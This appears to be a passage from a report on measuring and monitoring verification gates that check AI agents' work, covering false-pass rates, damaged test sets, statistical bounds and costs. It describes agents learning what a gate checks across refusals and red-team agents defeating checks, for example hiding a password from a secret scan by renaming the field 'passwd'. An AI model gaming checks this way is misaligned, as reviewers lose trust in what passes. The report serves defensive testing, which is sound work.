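The overall chance of a false pass can be lower or higher than the independence assumption implies. If all three submissions contain the same defect, a gate that catches it once will probably catch it every time, and the overall chance stays near 10%. But the agent also learns from each refusal what the gate checks for, so the value of a may rise from one attempt to the next. Bhardwaj and colleagues raise this possibility but have too few attempts to test it. A team can record the attempt number with each verdict and check passes on later attempts more closely.

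Submitting different work differs from checking the same work again, a distinction that *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also draws. Rerunning a fixed check on unchanged files adds no information unless its result can vary between runs. Model judges can vote differently, but they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, so a majority vote would accept them too.

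Iyengar also proves that voting makes accepted work worse in the long run when it increases false passes by a larger factor than correct passes. For example, accepted work gets worse if voting raises the acceptance rate of sound work from 80% to 95% but doubles that of defective work from 10% to 20%. Real judges met this condition on the math problems but not on a set of science questions.

### Building a test set

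To measure a and b, a team needs sound and defective work with known labels. One way to get it is to start with finished, correct work, copy it, and change each copy in a way whose effect is known. For the billing gate, the set might include these cases:

| Change to the finished work | Label |
|---|---|
| Rename a variable throughout the rounding code | Sound |
| Replace the fix with a different correct method | Sound |
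| Restore the original rounding line | Defective |
| Correct only the invoice in the bug report | Defective |
| Delete 12 of the 212 tests | Defective |
| Remove one file's text from a copy of the receipts | Defective |

Before running the gate, the team labels each case according to the change it made. It must not discard a damaged case as harmless because the gate passed it. Those cases are the false passes, so discarding them would give any gate a perfect score on damaged cases.

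Someone who hasn't seen the gate should design the damage used to test it. If the gate's author designs it, the test covers only failures the author had thought of. Bhardwaj and colleagues used two methods to keep the designers blind to the gates. In the first, a program applied simple damage, such as emptying a file or replacing its contents with filler. An automated test prevented that program from importing the gates, reading their source code or treating particular tasks differently.

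In the second, five AI agents saw each task's purpose and a finished version but not the checker. They had to satisfy the wording of the requirement while defeating its intent. One kept a contract clause's heading and negated the obligation beneath it. Another pinned a software dependency to a version that nobody had released, and another got a password past a scan for secrets by renaming the field "passwd". Their 38 cases exposed 16 defects in the gates.

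Labels fixed in advance can still be wrong. One agent changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labeled the change as damage, but the two numbers are equal, so the gate was right to pass it. A person should therefore compare surprising results with the written requirement before anyone changes the gate.

The sound cases should also be varied. Bhardwaj and colleagues made their sound cases by altering work that the gates had already accepted, so those cases probably resembled the kind of work the gates tend to accept. A better test of b would add correct work from other sources, such as past fixes that engineers approved before the gate existed.

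Every case also has to be counted. At one point, 84 of the researchers' 233 mechanically altered cases returned "incapacity" instead of a verdict and were left out of the calculation, which made the false-pass rate for the rest look perfect. Earlier, the measuring software had covered only 34 of 57 tasks, without warning, because it could run only one kind of gate. A report should list cases without a verdict next to the two error rates.

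### A perfect score and a fresh test

Bhardwaj and colleagues found and repaired 47 defects, most of them vacuous checks, then reran their full test set. The gates accepted none of the 209 damaged cases and refused none of the 62 sound ones. But the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to guide the repairs, so this result mainly showed that the test set could not reveal any more defects.

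The researchers then froze the gates and tested them on a new kind of damage. The earlier mechanical damage had destroyed whole files, while the new damage kept the structure and removed the content. It left forms with every field present but blank, documents with headings but no text, and programs whose functions did nothing.

| | Damage that guided the repairs | New family of damage |
|---|---|---|
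| Damaged cases accepted | 0 of 209 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
| Sound cases refused | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |

The raw count was 21 false passes in 67 cases. When the researchers compared those 21 with the written requirements, they found that seven weren't defective. One task, for instance, required that no test contain a fixed delay, and emptying the tests had removed the delays. The researchers excluded all seven, which left 14 false passes in 60 cases. They don't report a similar review of the damaged cases that the gates refused, so some of those may also have been wrongly labeled defective.

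Ten of the 14 remaining cases passed because the rules applied to "every" item in a collection that was now empty. Three others passed because the researchers had fixed the runbook gate that accepted headings with nothing beneath them, but hadn't fixed three similar gates with the same weakness. One of those gates accepted a data-processing agreement whose clauses were all blank.

The 23.3% shows that the perfect score meant little. It doesn't estimate how often these gates would fail in use, because nobody knows how often agents hand in hollow documents. A team should keep at least one family of damage out of the repair work, use it for the final measurement, and create a new family after repairing any failures that measurement reveals.

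Testing a gate with a new family of damage can still miss a whole class of error. Both kinds of damage altered the agent's files, so neither could expose self-attested checks in the harness. Outside reviewers found those checks by reading the code.

### What zero errors can show

If the true false-pass rate is a, the chance of seeing no false passes in n independent cases is (1 − a)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of a that would make this chance 5%:

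upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation on the right is known as the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no trial patient had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The formula also gives the number of clean cases needed to reach a chosen bound:

| Clean independent cases | Upper bound on the error rate |
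|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Small tests therefore establish very little. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which measured damage by agents, reports that after zero harmful runs out of 8, the true rate of harmful runs could still be as high as 36.9%, and after zero out of 16, as high as 20.6%. These bounds are slightly higher than the formula's because they come from two-sided intervals.

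For 209 clean cases, the formula gives a bound of 1.4%, and Bhardwaj and colleagues report 1.8% from a more cautious formula. Both bounds apply only to damage like that in the test set, so the new family's rate of 23.3%, which is for a different kind of damage, doesn't contradict them.

The cases also have to be independent. In Gao and colleagues' replay, 1,877 revisions passed the withheld tests and none was wrong. Treating these as independent would give an upper bound of 0.16% on the error rate. But they came from only 30 Python functions, and revisions of one function all face the same tests, so those tests can miss the same error in many revisions. Counting each function once gives a bound of 9.5%.

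The same adjustment weakens the result for the repaired gates. Their 171 mechanically damaged cases came from 57 tasks, three from each. Counting each task once would raise the bound from about 2% to about 5%. This is the cautious choice, and the right figure may lie between the two if cases from the same task are only partly related.

When a test finds errors, a team can calculate a confidence interval for the error rate by resampling whole tasks. A program draws tasks at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the error rate across all their cases. It repeats this thousands of times. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) handles its 24 reused tasks this way. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) groups results by code repository, because tasks from one repository tend to succeed and fail together. Resampling can't produce a useful bound from zero errors, since every new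 sample would also contain zero.

A clean record of single attempts supports an even weaker claim about a long run. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether agents can complete dangerous tasks with several steps. Suppose an agent fails all ten trials at each of four steps. Under the paper's assumptions, this record can support a claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but in only 10 attempts if it keeps each step it has passed. The same caution applies to a harness that saves each stage's approval, because bad work can get through with one false pass at each stage, even if those passes don't happen in a row.

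### Monitoring a gate in use

A test set measures the gate before deployment, but the agent's work will change afterward. There is little settled guidance on what to do then. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, quote practitioners who repeatedly asked for monitoring methods. For the billing company, a reasonable routine would be:

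| When | What to do | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | Record the verdict, attempt number, delay, cost and versions of the gate and model | Sudden changes |
| Every week | Count unresolved verdicts by cause | A broken recorder, a timeout or missing evidence |
| Every month | Have people check random samples of passes and refusals | Defective accepted work and mistaken refusals |
| After a change to the model, tools or task mix | Rerun the test set and add new damage | Changes in a and b |
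| After a defect escapes | Add it and several variations to the test set | Other gates with the same weakness |

The samples should be random rather than drawn from customers' complaints, which reveal only the defects customers notice. The people who check the samples shouldn't see the gate's verdict first, since a confident explanation can sway them.

These audits and the test set measure different things. Suppose the gate handles 1,000 submissions in a month, passes 933 and refuses 67, as in the second column of the earlier table. The company checks all 67 refusals and finds that 18 were correct. It also checks 150 random passes and finds no defects. If the cases are independent, up to 2% of passes could still be defective, which is about 18 submissions. The gate might therefore have caught anywhere from half to all of the defective submissions. The audit gives good evidence about the quality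 of accepted work, but the company still needs the damaged cases to measure a.

A new model can change a as well as d. Iyengar confirmed on three sets of programming tasks that wrong answers from more capable models get past checks more often. An upgrade could therefore reduce the number of defects while making the remaining ones harder to catch. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against reusing a judge's error rates from one model for another without justification.

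Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two ways a gate can become less reliable without any change to its own code. Its reference data can go out of date, so that it starts refusing sound work, and someone usually complains. The format of the work can also change so that the gate still runs but no longer checks anything, and nobody complains because everything passes. The researchers suggest rerunning the same damaged cases as the project changes, because a falling detection rate would reveal the second problem.

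Retesting everything after each small change would take a lot of work. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the results that depend on what changed. If the company changed how its agent reads files, it would retest the coverage check but could keep its results for the rounding tests. This is sensible, but nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions, and a team can easily overlook a dependency.

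### Delay and cost per caught error

A gate's cost includes the checks it runs on every submission and the work caused by its mistaken refusals. Let c be the cost of one check and k the cost of handling one mistaken refusal. Then

cost per caught error = (c + b(1 − d)k) / ((1 − a)d)

Suppose a check costs $0.50 and takes four minutes, while a mistaken refusal costs $10 and takes 30 minutes to resolve. With the same gate as before, the results are:

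| | d = 0.30 | d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per caught error | $3.15 | $55 |
| Delay per caught error | 19 minutes | About 5 hours |

The delay per error caught is the total delay across all submissions divided by the number of errors caught. It excludes the time the agent spends repairing work that the gate correctly refused, which a team should record separately.

In Gao and colleagues' replay, requiring the visible tests to pass raised the average number of revisions from 1.03 to 1.55, or about 1.9 extra revisions for each wrong completion prevented. Their strictest rule required about 4.2 extra revisions for each one prevented and also lost 311 correct completions. Defects were common in that experiment, so a team whose agent rarely fails should expect more extra revisions for each defect caught.

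Whether $55 is too much depends on what an error would cost. It is worth paying if a wrong rounding rule would otherwise reach thousands of invoices, but not if a developer would spot the mistake in a minute. The company could run its tests on every submission and save slower checks for unattended or high-value work, where defects are more common or do more harm.
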